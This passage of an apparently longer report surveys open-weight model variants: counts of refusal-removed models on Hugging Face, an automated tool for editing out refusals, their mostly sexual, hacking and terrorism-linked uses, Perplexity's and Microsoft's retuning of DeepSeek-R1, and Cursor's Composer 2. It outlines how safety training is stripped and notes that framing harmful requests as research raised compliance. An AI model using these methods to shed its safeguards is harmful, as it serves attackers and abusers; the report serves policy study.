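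In all these experiments, the researchers trained the models themselves and knew what was in the data. The results establish what fine-tuning can do to a model's values, but not how often it has changed values among the tens of thousands of Qwen derivatives on the Hub. That depends on the training data thousands of people used, and most of them have never published it.

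## Models with their refusals removed

Models with their refusals removed are easier to count than other variants, because their makers usually advertise the change in the model's name or tags. People make them by training a model on compliant answers, merging it with a model that already complies, or editing its weights to suppress the internal pattern behind refusals, which is called abliteration. The most detailed survey found about 3,500 originals on the Hub and more than 8,000 compressed copies. Most of them differ from their base models in much the same way, so they add far fewer new sets of values than there are models.

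### What the survey counted

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The company searched the Hub for 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything that 15 prolific makers had published. OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as irrelevant.

| Type of repository | Number |
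|---|---|
| Original refusal-removed models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of them | 8,164 |
| Merges | 547 |
| Datasets for making them | 178 |
| Total | 12,360 |

GPT-5 judged each repository once, and nobody checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Copying is far more concentrated. At least 1,011 accounts published compressed copies, but three of them made 52% of the copies. Only 24% of the accounts that published originals also published copies.

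### Why the totals disagree

Several other counts are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Source | Data up to | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 | Any model without proper safeguards, including copies |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching keywords, including "roleplay" |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 12,360 | Originals, copies, merges and datasets |
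| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models with directly edited weights |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with one of three tags |

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from models they had already labelled and trained a program to recognise others by their descriptions, base models and training data. Their definition includes models that never had refusals to remove, such as the pretrained model Mistral-7B, which is the most downloaded on their list, with 20 million downloads. The list also includes Zephyr, which was built on Mistral-7B, and Perplexity's R1 1776.

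Of the 11,598 models in the earlier count, 8,647 are compressed copies. The remaining 2,951 are reasonably close to the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs counted eight months later, given that the two counts used different definitions.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 repositories through a keyword search and recorded their downloads. Together they had 43.1 million, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single popular Qwen model. The 20 most-downloaded accounts received 86% of those downloads.

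The July 2026 figure comes from Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*. It is lower than 10a Labs' March total, but that doesn't mean the number fell, because a count by tag misses models labelled in other words, and 10a Labs included merges and datasets. The number of models with directly edited weights rose from about 600 in 2024 to over 6,000 by May 2026, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR.

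10a Labs' 3,471 originals are the best starting point for a question about values. Even the full 12,360 models make up only about half a percent of those on the Hub.

### Why these models persist

Each original has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but one maker's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while all the others average about two. Compression seems to preserve the removal of refusals. When Lin and colleagues put harmful requests to a sample of models, compressed copies complied with 68% of the requests and the models they came from with 72%.

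These copies are the main reason refusal-removed models are hard to withdraw. If Hugging Face deletes an original, other accounts still offer it in formats that run on a laptop. One of the three biggest copying accounts and its 936 files have disappeared from the Hub since 10a Labs collected the data, but the originals and other people's copies were unaffected. Lin and colleagues also found a third of their 11,598 models on at least one of five platforms outside the Hub, mostly the Chinese sites OpenCSG and ModelScope.

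10a Labs points out that acting against a few copying accounts would affect the supply more than pursuing a thousand makers. That is true for existing files, but the effect might not last, because compressing a model is easy and someone else could take over. Acting against the accounts would also remove many ordinary models. One of the three accounts has converted more than 26,000 models, and only a small share of them have had their refusals removed.

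### What happened when removal became easier

Editing a model's weights to remove refusals required programming skill and some knowledge of how language models work internally until November 2025, when a free tool that automates the job came into use. According to the law firm Akerman, a Financial Times journalist testing the tool removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

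| | 22 months before | 4.5 months after |
|---|---|---|
| Originals published per month | About 89 | About 338 |
| Known makers by the end of the period | About 640 | Over 1,055 |
| New makers per month | About 29 | About 92 |

The last row follows from the one above it. The rate at which new makers appeared tripled, which is a more useful comparison than the total number of makers because the total can only go up. People who used the tool also made more models each, averaging 4.6 compared with 2.1 for those who fine-tuned on data with the refusals filtered out.

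This is the closest thing to a test of the claim that cheaper modification leads to more models, but it isn't a controlled experiment, and several other factors could have raised the numbers.

Output was probably already rising before the tool appeared. The tool accounted for 132 originals in November, or 55.5% of that month's total, so makers published about 106 others. If 106 is closer to the true monthly rate just before the tool appeared, output roughly tripled, compared with the near-quadrupling that the 22-month average suggests.

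The tool also doesn't account for all of the later output. It was used to make 54% of originals in early 2026. At 338 originals a month, that leaves about 155 a month not attributed to it, which is also well above 89. Some of those may have been made with the tool too, because the survey found no indication of how 21% of all originals were made, and for another 17% it found only the general method, not the tool.

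New base models are the most plausible rival explanation. Sokhansanj found that refusal-removed models multiplied in waves after major releases, and that growth slowed in 2025, when there were fewer notable releases. Which models people modify also depends on what is available. The share of new repositories in the survey built on Chinese base models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mostly because of Qwen. But a new base model doesn't explain why one tool's share of originals rose from zero in October to more than half in November.

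Finally, the tool may have made models easier to find. Its name has become one of the Hub's usual tags for this kind of model, so a keyword search will find models made with it more reliably than a hand-made model with a vague description. Makers may also have deleted some early models before 10a Labs looked.

Some of the tool's users would have made their models without it. But even if only half of the roughly 183 models made with it each month were additional, the tool would have doubled the earlier monthly average. An easier method very probably caused a large part of the rise.

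But the tool doesn't use preference fine-tuning or any other training on example answers. The result is therefore evidence about cheap modification in general, and evidence against preference fine-tuning being the main cause of growth in this group of models. In Lin and colleagues' data from mid-2025, 1,620 models came from training or fine-tuning and 548 from direct editing. By May 2026, directly edited models outnumbered those made by all other methods, according to research that WYSU cites from NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre. 10a Labs mentions DPO as one way to remove refusals but doesn't count the models made with it.

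Price explains little of the jump in output, because removing refusals was already cheap for anyone who knew how. Sokhansanj cites researchers who used adapters to strip most of the safety training from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200 with 2024 technology. Output jumped when the work no longer required expertise.

### Use followed a different path

10a Labs also searched GitHub for signs of use and found 1,643 applications that run on refusal-removed models, recommend them or use them by default. About 30 new ones appeared a month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month in late 2025. The pace began to increase in mid-2025, months before the new tool.

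Instead, it coincided with the growth of a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. The instructions for 43% of the applications mention this program, and only 14% mention downloading from the Hub directly. One family of models powers 30% of the applications, mainly because the program's catalogue offers it by default. Developers evidently use what is easy to install, so another thousand originals on the Hub may change little about what people run.

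Most of the applications are also small. Together they have about 11,600 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, or seven each.

### One change or thousands of value systems

Sokhansanj tested 20 models modified to remove refusals and five unmodified models on 50 unsafe prompts. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the prompts and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance increased least on prompts asking for biased or stereotyped content, perhaps because the people who remove refusals care less about those.

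If removing refusals did nothing else, a thousand such models would amount to a thousand repetitions of one change, and each would keep the rest of its base model's values. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, tested this on a political subject. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared two models with their refusal-removed versions, one from Nvidia and one from the Qwen family. Each model had to answer yes or no to pairs of opposing statements, mostly about Taiwan's sovereignty. The score S is the average difference between the probability of a yes to Taiwan's side and a yes to Beijing's side over n pairs:

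$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P_i(\text{yes to Taiwan's side})-P_i(\text{yes to Beijing's side})\big]$$

The scale runs from −1 for a model that always takes Beijing's side to +1 for one that always takes Taiwan's. Ko asked each question in English, in the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, and in the simplified characters used in mainland China.

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
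|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Nvidia, refusals removed | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, refusals removed | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, refusals removed, with a system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

Removing refusals hardly changed the Nvidia model's position, and changing the script had a far larger effect. Removing refusals mainly raised the model's probability of answering yes to statements on both sides, and subtracting one probability from the other cancels most of that increase.

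The Qwen model changed more. The original refused 23 of 27 times when asked about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and the modified version never refused. Its answers also moved towards Taiwan's position. But it still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, with a probability of at least 0.77 in every script, and it still used Beijing's official terms for the events of 1989. Someone who installs such a model to escape Chinese censorship gets answers to more questions, but some are still the official ones.

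A four-sentence system prompt had a much larger effect than removing refusals. It stated Taiwan's position as fact, so the high scores show how readily the model follows instructions, and Ko expects the opposite prompt to work too. All the models were compressed to about 2 bits per weight. Ferrara found that behaviour had already begun to break down at that level, so the exact scores may not hold for less compressed versions.

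Removing refusals also appears to change behavior it isn't meant to change. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, asked a Gemma model, a Qwen model and a refusal-removed version of each to predict whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall each week for 18 weeks. The original models never refused the task. Given identical information, the modified Gemma still predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often than the original, and the modified Qwen 7.4 points more often. On a scale from 0 to 1, the modified Qwen's stated confidence was 0.109 higher than the original's, while the modified Gemma's was 0.008 lower. None of the models predicted the market well.

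These side effects are measurable, and a bank using such a model to make decisions should care about them, but they fall far short of a new set of values. Fafuła tested one task in one language with models from a single maker, and acknowledges that the optimism could be a more general positivity.

The directly edited models therefore mostly share one change, with side effects that vary by base model. Ten people who remove the refusals from the same Qwen model probably produce ten variants that agree on nearly everything. The number of distinct sets of values among the edited models is closer to the number of base models people have modified than to the number of original variants.

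Training a model on new material can teach it new attitudes as well as compliance. Lin and colleagues describe an application that uses a model fine-tuned on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. The model answered nearly all of 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred, in language that judge models rated as very harmful. Its values are new, unlike those of an edited Qwen. The available counts don't show how many models like this exist.

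For shared norms, the number of models missing the same rule matters more than the variety among them. Thousands have had a rule removed that nearly all makers share, and most have nothing in its place.

### What people use them for

People who make these models give several reasons for removing refusals. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that very few companies decide what is acceptable, which creates a "stifling intellectual climate", and that reserving unrestricted models for the powerful would lock in their power. The developer compares a language model to a search engine and sees criminal use as a consequence of its being a tool. Other users dislike it when ordinary models decline harmless requests.

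Security researchers need models without refusals because testing a company's defences can involve writing phishing emails, which an ordinary model declines to do. Police may want to simulate a terrorist attack. A start-up began selling a refusal-removed model for security testing in August 2026, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The model still won't write about self-harm or child sexual abuse. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that American companies were commercialising dangerous capabilities without any oversight.

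The tags that makers give these models suggest that sex and fiction are much more common purposes than security. In Lin and colleagues' data, which include copies, 30% of models had tags for sexual role-play and 20% for sexual or other adult storytelling. Under 4% had tags for offensive cybersecurity, and a similar share had tags for medical advice and anatomy. A model can have several purposes. For the largest group, 44% of models, makers promised only uncensored content in general.

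Estimates of how much of the use is malicious differ widely. GPT-5 classed 25% of the 1,643 applications in 10a Labs' study as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware, and the rest as ambiguous, including many chatbots and document-processing programs. Two people who reviewed 229 GitHub applications for Lin and colleagues judged only 14 malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. They thought most of the rest had benign purposes. The studies used different definitions as well as different dates, so the gap isn't good evidence that misuse has grown.

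Lin and colleagues traced 52 commercial websites to models on their list. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered hacking help or malicious code. One role-play service had over 14,000 active users, and its users had reportedly shared prompts involving child sexual abuse. They also found 32 posts on three underground forums that promoted such models or explained how to use them.

There is less evidence of physical harm. WYSU reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on Trump Tower. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) cites more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to over 70 deaths. They involved at least 11 AI tools, but Hadley doesn't say how many, if any, had their refusals removed. Private use goes unseen, so the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that such models are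 harmless.

Ordinary models also help more than their makers intend. Hadley's organisation, Tech Against Terrorism, put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, including two with their refusals removed, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all 27 models, around a third of responses gave real help, and presenting a request as research instead of stating a harmful purpose raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Someone planning an attack may therefore not need a model with its refusals removed to get answers, and running one privately mainly adds secrecy.

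## Companies that retune open models: Perplexity's R1 1776 and commercial tuning services

Some of the models with deliberately changed values come from companies. In February 2025 Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to answer questions that the Chinese government treats as sensitive. Perplexity used supervised fine-tuning on about 40,000 example answers, with no preference pairs. It found no censorship in its own tests afterwards, but outside researchers found some in a compressed copy that Perplexity was serving to customers. Most companies that tune models want help with routine tasks, such as accurate summaries of phone calls. In 2026 OpenAI began closing the service that let companies tune its models.

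### DeepSeek-R1 on Chinese politics

DeepSeek-R1's responses depended partly on who was running it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the model on 646 sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, through DeepSeek's own interface, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer. The error probably comes from a filter around the model, which is absent when someone else runs the weights. *Relative Bias* (2025) found a similar difference in the answers themselves. On questions about China, the version on DeepSeek's website was more biased than other makers' models, but a copy on Amazon Web Services was not. On 100 questions about American politics, the two versions gave nearly identical results.

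Moving R1 to another server doesn't remove all of its censorship, though, since Naseh and colleagues found political evasions in copies they ran privately. They also tested DeepSeek-V3, an earlier general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 gave stock patriotic replies to 1,296 and refused 48, about 13% in total. V3 was bound to look better because the prompts were chosen for R1's failures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that R1 acquired much of its censorship late in training. That may help explain why modest further training could undo it.

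R1's slant also varies with the language of the question. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used GPT-4o to label 1,200 R1 answers in each of three written forms. It found an anti-American slant in 5% of answers in simplified Chinese, 2.4% in traditional Chinese and 0.4% in English. A company that retuned and tested R1 only in English would miss most of this slant.

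### How Perplexity retuned it

Perplexity had a commercial reason to retune R1. eWeek quotes the company as saying it couldn't use R1's reasoning without first dealing with the model's bias and censorship.

According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, a newsletter article about the release, human experts listed around 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognise text on those topics in several languages and used it to select 40,000 prompts. The team discarded any that contained personal information and produced a factual answer to each of the rest, including a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style. It then trained R1 on these prompts and answers, without using DPO.

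If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, training on them would cost about $580 at the late-2026 price for GLM-5.3, an open model of similar size. The experts, the classifier and the answers probably cost far more.

Perplexity tested its model and others on over 1,000 prompts in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges rated how much each answer evaded the question or censored it outright, but Perplexity didn't say how it combined their ratings.

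| Model | Answers rated as censored |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | About 73% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 5% |
| o3-mini | About 1% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
| R1 1776 | 0% |

With no failures in 1,000 prompts, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%, but only for prompts like those in the test. Perplexity chose both the training and test topics, so a subject that its experts overlooked could be missing from both. Perplexity's rate for V3 was 73%, while Naseh and colleagues' was 13%, so Perplexity seems to have used a stricter standard or harder prompts.

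R1 1776 kept nearly all of R1's reasoning ability. On three of four public benchmarks, covering general knowledge, reading and mathematics, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. On the fourth, AIME 2024, a math contest for strong high-school students, R1 1776 scored 79.8% and R1 scored 80.96%. The contest has 30 problems, so the gap is about a third of a problem.

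### Censorship that returned after compression

Perplexity also retuned a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 to reason like R1. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) searched for subjects that this version of R1 1776 would still refuse to discuss. They compared the model at 16 bits per weight with a copy compressed to 8 bits.

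The compressed copy refused to discuss ten groups of topics sensitive to the Chinese government, including Taiwan, human rights and the COVID-19 pandemic, while the full model refused none of them. When the researchers asked about Tiananmen Square in 1989, the full model described the protests and the crackdown, but the compressed copy refused without reasoning about the question.

Perplexity's customers had the same problem. One of the company's engineers confirmed to the researchers that it had evaluated the full model but was serving the compressed one. People who paid for an uncensored model were therefore getting a partly censored one. Perplexity had fixed this by 8 April 2025.

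The failure is surprising, because Ferrara's compressed copies of two other models kept their behaviour down to about 4 bits. It may have happened because retuning changed most of the weights by no more than the rounding error that 8-bit storage adds. If so, compression more easily damages values from a short retuning than those from the maker's much longer training. Variants would also be harder to count, because some compressed copies of the large R1 1776 might answer more like DeepSeek's original than like Perplexity's version. Rager and colleagues tested only the smaller model, so how the large model's compressed copies behave is unknown.

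In the same tests, the compressed copy of R1 1776 still refused requests about weapons, fraud and self-harm, as every other model did, so it isn't a refusal-removed model in the usual sense. Lin and colleagues list R1 1776 among models without proper safeguards, which looks too harsh for this version. It did answer on a few subjects unrelated to China that DeepSeek's version refused, such as drug use and academic cheating. The political retuning may have weakened those refusals by accident, though the search doesn't find every refusal and some of the differences could be chance.

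### Microsoft's version

Microsoft also retuned DeepSeek-R1. Its *MAI-DS-R1* page describes a model trained to answer questions on blocked topics and to refuse harmful requests more often. Microsoft used 110,000 safety examples from a public dataset and about 350,000 of its own multilingual examples on subjects where people had reported bias. This was again supervised fine-tuning, with more than 11 times as many examples as Perplexity used.

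According to Microsoft, DeepSeek-R1 itself wrote the reasoning and answers for both sets. This is plausible, since Rager and colleagues found that DeepSeek's model has detailed knowledge of subjects it refuses to discuss. But R1's answers about Taiwan, for example, could also carry its slant, so whether the answers are balanced depends heavily on how carefully Microsoft instructed the model and checked what it wrote.

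Microsoft reports that MAI-DS-R1 answers most of the questions R1 blocked and does better than R1 1776. Perplexity had already reported a perfect score for R1 1776 in its own evaluation, so the two companies must have used different tests or standards.

Neither model has become a standard replacement for R1. Perplexity's page for the large R1 1776 showed about 57,000 downloads a month in late 2025. OpenRouter passes requests to many hosting companies, and its *MAI DS R1* page shows that none of them has served Microsoft's model since 12 December 2025. Neither company's changes carry over to DeepSeek's newer models.

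### Whether retuning removes a slant or replaces it

Perplexity's evaluation of R1 1776 measured evasion and censorship, so it can't support the company's description of the model as unbiased. A model that took the US government's side on every question would pass.

The claim is strongest on plain matters of fact. Chinese troops killed protesters in Beijing in 1989, and a model that now says so instead of changing the subject has corrected an omission without adding an opinion. But any direct answer about Taiwan's political status favours one side. The choice of topics is also partly political, because Perplexity's experts listed what China censors and nobody made a similar list of subjects that American models evade.

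American models aren't a neutral standard either. Fortune (2026) reports research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A study in *Nature* traced some of this kind of influence to Chinese state media in the training data. GPT-4o scored a perfect 0% on Perplexity's test, so a model can get that score and still have a slant that changes with the language. Fortune also reports a finding by the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up. Models from four big American companies, including Meta, were more than twice as likely to decline a request to criticise a government if that government restricts political speech.

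Models still differ widely in how often they refuse. CEIAS, a European research institute, summarises a 2026 study that put 145 politically sensitive questions to nine models. The Chinese models declined 30 to 60% of the time and the Western ones 0 to 3%. When the Chinese models answered, they were more likely to leave out key information or invent facts. But the gap depends on the questions. In *Model Audit*, a 2026 test about political leaders, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of prompts and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%.

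Ko's test of opposing statements about Taiwan would better show how far the retuning moved the model. On its scale, −1 is Beijing's position and +1 is Taiwan's. If DeepSeek-R1 scored −0.4, a retuned version that scored 0 would have lost its slant. One that scored +0.6 would lean towards Taiwan's position about as much as an unmodified model from the American company Nvidia did in Ko's test. Both versions could be "100% uncensored" by Perplexity's standard. Until someone runs a test like this on R1 1776 in both English and Chinese, the safest description is that Perplexity removed a set of refusals and stock replies and moved the model's defaults towards those of American makers by an unknown amount.

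Governments that like neither set of defaults have other options. Switzerland's public consortium trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The Swiss could therefore shape every stage of training, including pretraining, whereas a retuned DeepSeek model keeps whatever it absorbed from DeepSeek's data. Training a model from scratch also takes far more computing than Perplexity's approach. The French company Mistral sells a middle option. Its Forge platform, launched in March 2026, lets companies and governments build their own models, VentureBeat reports, with tools for pretraining on their own documents, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A system prompt is a cheaper option because it requires no training. Ko's four-sentence prompt moved a Qwen model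 almost entirely to Taiwan's position.

### What ordinary companies tune for

Few companies want what Perplexity wanted from fine-tuning. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, used to recommend fine-tuning for teaching a model a new task, drawing on a company's own knowledge, or producing a particular style or format. In its guide to preference fine-tuning, OpenAI suggests using the method for summaries that focus on the right things and chat messages with the right tone.

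The companies that have described their projects mostly wanted better results on one job, and none of the jobs described here involves a contested question. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* features SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company that tuned the model to summarise customer calls and list what staff should do next. The company reported 73% more positive feedback on its agents' responses. Thomson Reuters planned to tune the same model on its legal and tax expertise. GitHub's *Open source AI is already finding its way into production* describes a monitoring software firm that wanted a model to turn plain English into the firm's own query language.

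Tuning a model's personality comes closer to changing its values. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, on OpenAI's forum, a customer describes using a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters because a prompt and retrieved documents weren't enough to keep a personality consistent. A character can be blunt or flattering, and can refuse requests that the base model would accept.

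Complying with the law can change a model's values. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that China requires developers to build models that uphold "Core Socialist Values", so the behaviour that Perplexity removed was partly a legal requirement for DeepSeek.

| Purpose | Example | Changes the model's values? |
|---|---|---|
| Output format | A company's own query language | Very unlikely |
| Accuracy on a task | SK Telecom's call summaries | Not on purpose |
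| Tone and personality | A consistent fictional character | Sometimes |
| Refusal rules | Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1 | Yes |
| Legal compliance | DeepSeek-R1 on Chinese politics | In this case, yes |

The second row is the most worrying because it probably covers a large share of business tuning. Graham and colleagues moved GPT-4.1 to the left by training it on fifty answers in the style of a human-resources consultant, and the same could happen to a model that a company trains on its staff's emails. A team that checks only whether the model's summaries are accurate wouldn't notice the shift.

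There is no good figure for how often each purpose occurs. The largest recent survey, which the research firm SlashData ran with Mozilla in May 2026, covered 1,494 developers who add AI to their applications. According to SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, 79% of them use open models, 71% use closed ones, and half use both. Of those who use open models, 51% run them in live products, compared with 63% of those who use closed models.

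The survey covered obstacles but not the purpose of tuning. Mozilla reports that 18% of the 1,411 developers named difficulty with fine-tuning or customising as a challenge. Computing costs came first at 27%, followed by security, privacy and compliance concerns at 26%. The 18% is hard to interpret, because fine-tuning may have become easy enough that most developers have no trouble with it, or most may never have tried it.

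### Tuning, prompts and retrieval

Companies can adapt a model more cheaply with a system prompt or with retrieval, in which a program searches the company's documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt.

A bank might want a chatbot that explains its fees, stays polite and never recommends an investment. Because the fees change, it makes sense for the chatbot to look them up in a current document. Training them into the weights would mean retraining the model with every new price list. The ban on recommending investments fits in one sentence of a system prompt, which the bank can change in a minute. Fine-tuning becomes worthwhile if the model keeps straying from the bank's tone, or if the instructions have grown so long that sending them with every question is expensive.

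All three methods can change the values a model expresses. The investment rule changes what customers hear whichever method the bank uses, and retrieval can do the same if the documents take a side. Only tuning produces a new model that someone could publish and count.

Sources disagree about what most companies do. In its report on Mistral's launch, VentureBeat describes choosing a general-purpose model and then fine-tuning it through a cloud provider as the familiar pattern of the past two years. Tessl, a company that sells tools for AI coding, writes that most firms rely on prompts and tools and only a few train models further. Futurum's *Mistral Forge Takes Aim at RAG. But Who Actually Needs Custom Models?* agrees with Tessl. Futurum thinks careful prompts or light fine-tuning are enough for customer service, which was the most popular use of generative AI in its survey of decision makers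 in the first half of 2026. All three sources give general impressions, and Mistral and Tessl both have products to sell.

OpenAI can see how many customers tune its models, so its behaviour is better evidence. In 2025 it included fine-tuning among seven lessons for businesses adopting AI, comparing it to having a suit tailored. A year later the company started shutting down its fine-tuning service. Companies don't usually close a paid service that is growing fast, although OpenAI may also have had more profitable uses for the chips.

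Large companies also lean towards closed models. Among professional developers who use closed models, the share running them in live products rises from 54% in small businesses to 73% in large enterprises, according to SlashData. For open models, the share rises only from 53% to 57%. Large enterprises could most easily afford to retune an open model, but the closed models they favour can increasingly be customised only through prompts and retrieval.

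### What closed-model providers still offer

| Provider | Models customers could tune | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 family | Existing active customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| Google | Gemini models, including 3.5 Flash | Still available |
| Anthropic, through AWS | Claude 3 Haiku | Ended in September 2026 |
| Cohere | Command models | Withdrawn in September 2025 |

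OpenAI closed its tuning service to new customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it shut out organisations that hadn't used a tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting training jobs from everyone else. According to OpenAI, GPT-4.1 and all the models customers have tuned from it go offline on 14 January, so a GPT-4.1 model tuned on the last possible day will be usable for little more than a week. OpenAI recommends moving to a GPT-6 model, which customers won't be able to tune.

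While the service lasts, it includes preference fine-tuning with DPO. OpenAI tests each tuned model in 13 categories, such as hate, self-harm and advice on illegal acts, and blocks it if too many answers in one category fail. One category is propaganda, which OpenAI defines as praise or assistance for an ideology that violates its policies, so much ordinary political content is allowed. Graham and colleagues used this service to train GPT-4.1 to lean right and to lean left, and their data passed OpenAI's checks. The checks seem to block extreme content but allow a shift in political outlook.

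Microsoft announced that from April it would be the only provider still fine-tuning OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and that customers had until 31 March 2026 to sign up. It plans to keep tuned versions of GPT-4o running until 31 March 2027.

In 2024, AWS's Bedrock was the only managed service that let customers tune one of Anthropic's Claude models, and it offered only Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, Bedrock stopped accepting new tuning jobs for Haiku on 10 March 2026 and retired the model six months later in the one region that offered tuning. Customers can apparently no longer tune any Claude model.

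The same thing happened to the other outside models on Bedrock. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed Claude 3 Haiku and seven of Meta's Llama models, along with Amazon's own. By the end of September all eight had been retired or had stopped accepting new tuning jobs.

Google, by contrast, offers preference fine-tuning for tastes that are hard to define with labels, as described in Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*. Customers can upload up to 10 million text-only examples and train adapters of up to rank 16. Google advises them to run supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first. Customers still can't count on keeping their tuned models. One customer with a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live product asked on Google's forum what to do when the model shut down in June 2026, because the newer Gemini models didn't support supervised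 fine-tuning yet.

Companies that still want to change a model's preferences can tune open-weight models on the same cloud services. In March 2026 Amazon added 12 open-weight models, including gpt-oss-120b and several from Qwen and DeepSeek, to SageMaker, its service for training models. Customers can tune them with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning without managing hardware, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). As closed providers withdraw, more companies will probably start from open models, many of them Chinese.

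### Private variants

Almost none of these company models appear on the Hub, and those tuned through OpenAI or Google can't, because they stay on the provider's servers. Companies also tune open models privately, sometimes for well-known products such as Composer, Cursor's coding model.

Providers rarely disclose how much their customers use tuned models, but Microsoft has said that hundreds of its customers have run trillions of tokens through tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. If a request and its answer total 1,000 tokens, each trillion tokens is a billion exchanges. A few hundred private models on one provider's service may have answered more questions than the thousands of refusal-removed models on the Hub, most of which hardly anyone downloads.

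Private models still aren't a large source of new values. Judging by the purposes companies describe, most do a narrow job and keep their base model's politics and refusals, apart from accidental shifts. In a count of variants, they probably resemble the task models on the Hub, in that only a small share have deliberately changed values. But the accidental changes could reach far more people, and outsiders can't test for them without access to the models.

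Private variants of closed models also don't last. When OpenAI switches off GPT-4.1 in January, every version that customers tuned from it will stop working on OpenAI's service. Anyone with a copy of R1 1776 and enough chips will still be able to run it.

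## Tracing a variant and assigning responsibility: Cursor's Composer and the European one-third rule

Perplexity named the model it had retuned, but when Cursor, an American maker of AI programming tools, launched Composer 2 in March 2026, it didn't say which model it had built on. A developer soon discovered from a stray label in Cursor's software that it was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers who have the weights of two models can tell almost without error whether they are related, but outsiders don't have Composer's weights. Even a proven relationship doesn't establish who gave a model a particular value. European regulators avoid that question by assigning responsibility according to how much computation a modification used, and hardly any of the variants described so far used enough to make the modifier responsible.

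### How Composer 2's origin came out

Cursor released Composer 2 on 19 March at about a tenth of the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Cursor's Kimi K2.5 Disclosure Miss, Explained*. It scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding benchmark, compared with 58.2 for Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, as listed in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). The launch materials presented it as a new Cursor model and did not name the model it was built on, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech*.

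A developer posting on X as Fynn then found an internal identifier containing the string "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317" in a response from Cursor's servers. The first part is Kimi K2.5, "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning, and the digits look like a date two days before the launch. Fynn's thread got millions of views, and by 21 March Cursor had confirmed the model's origin.

Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, estimated that roughly a quarter of the final model's training computation came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. The Decoder gives the quarter as a share of pretraining, so it isn't certain which computation Robinson's estimate covered. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and promised to be clearer about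 origins in future announcements. Moonshot wrote on its Kimi account that it was proud to provide the foundation, and that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI.

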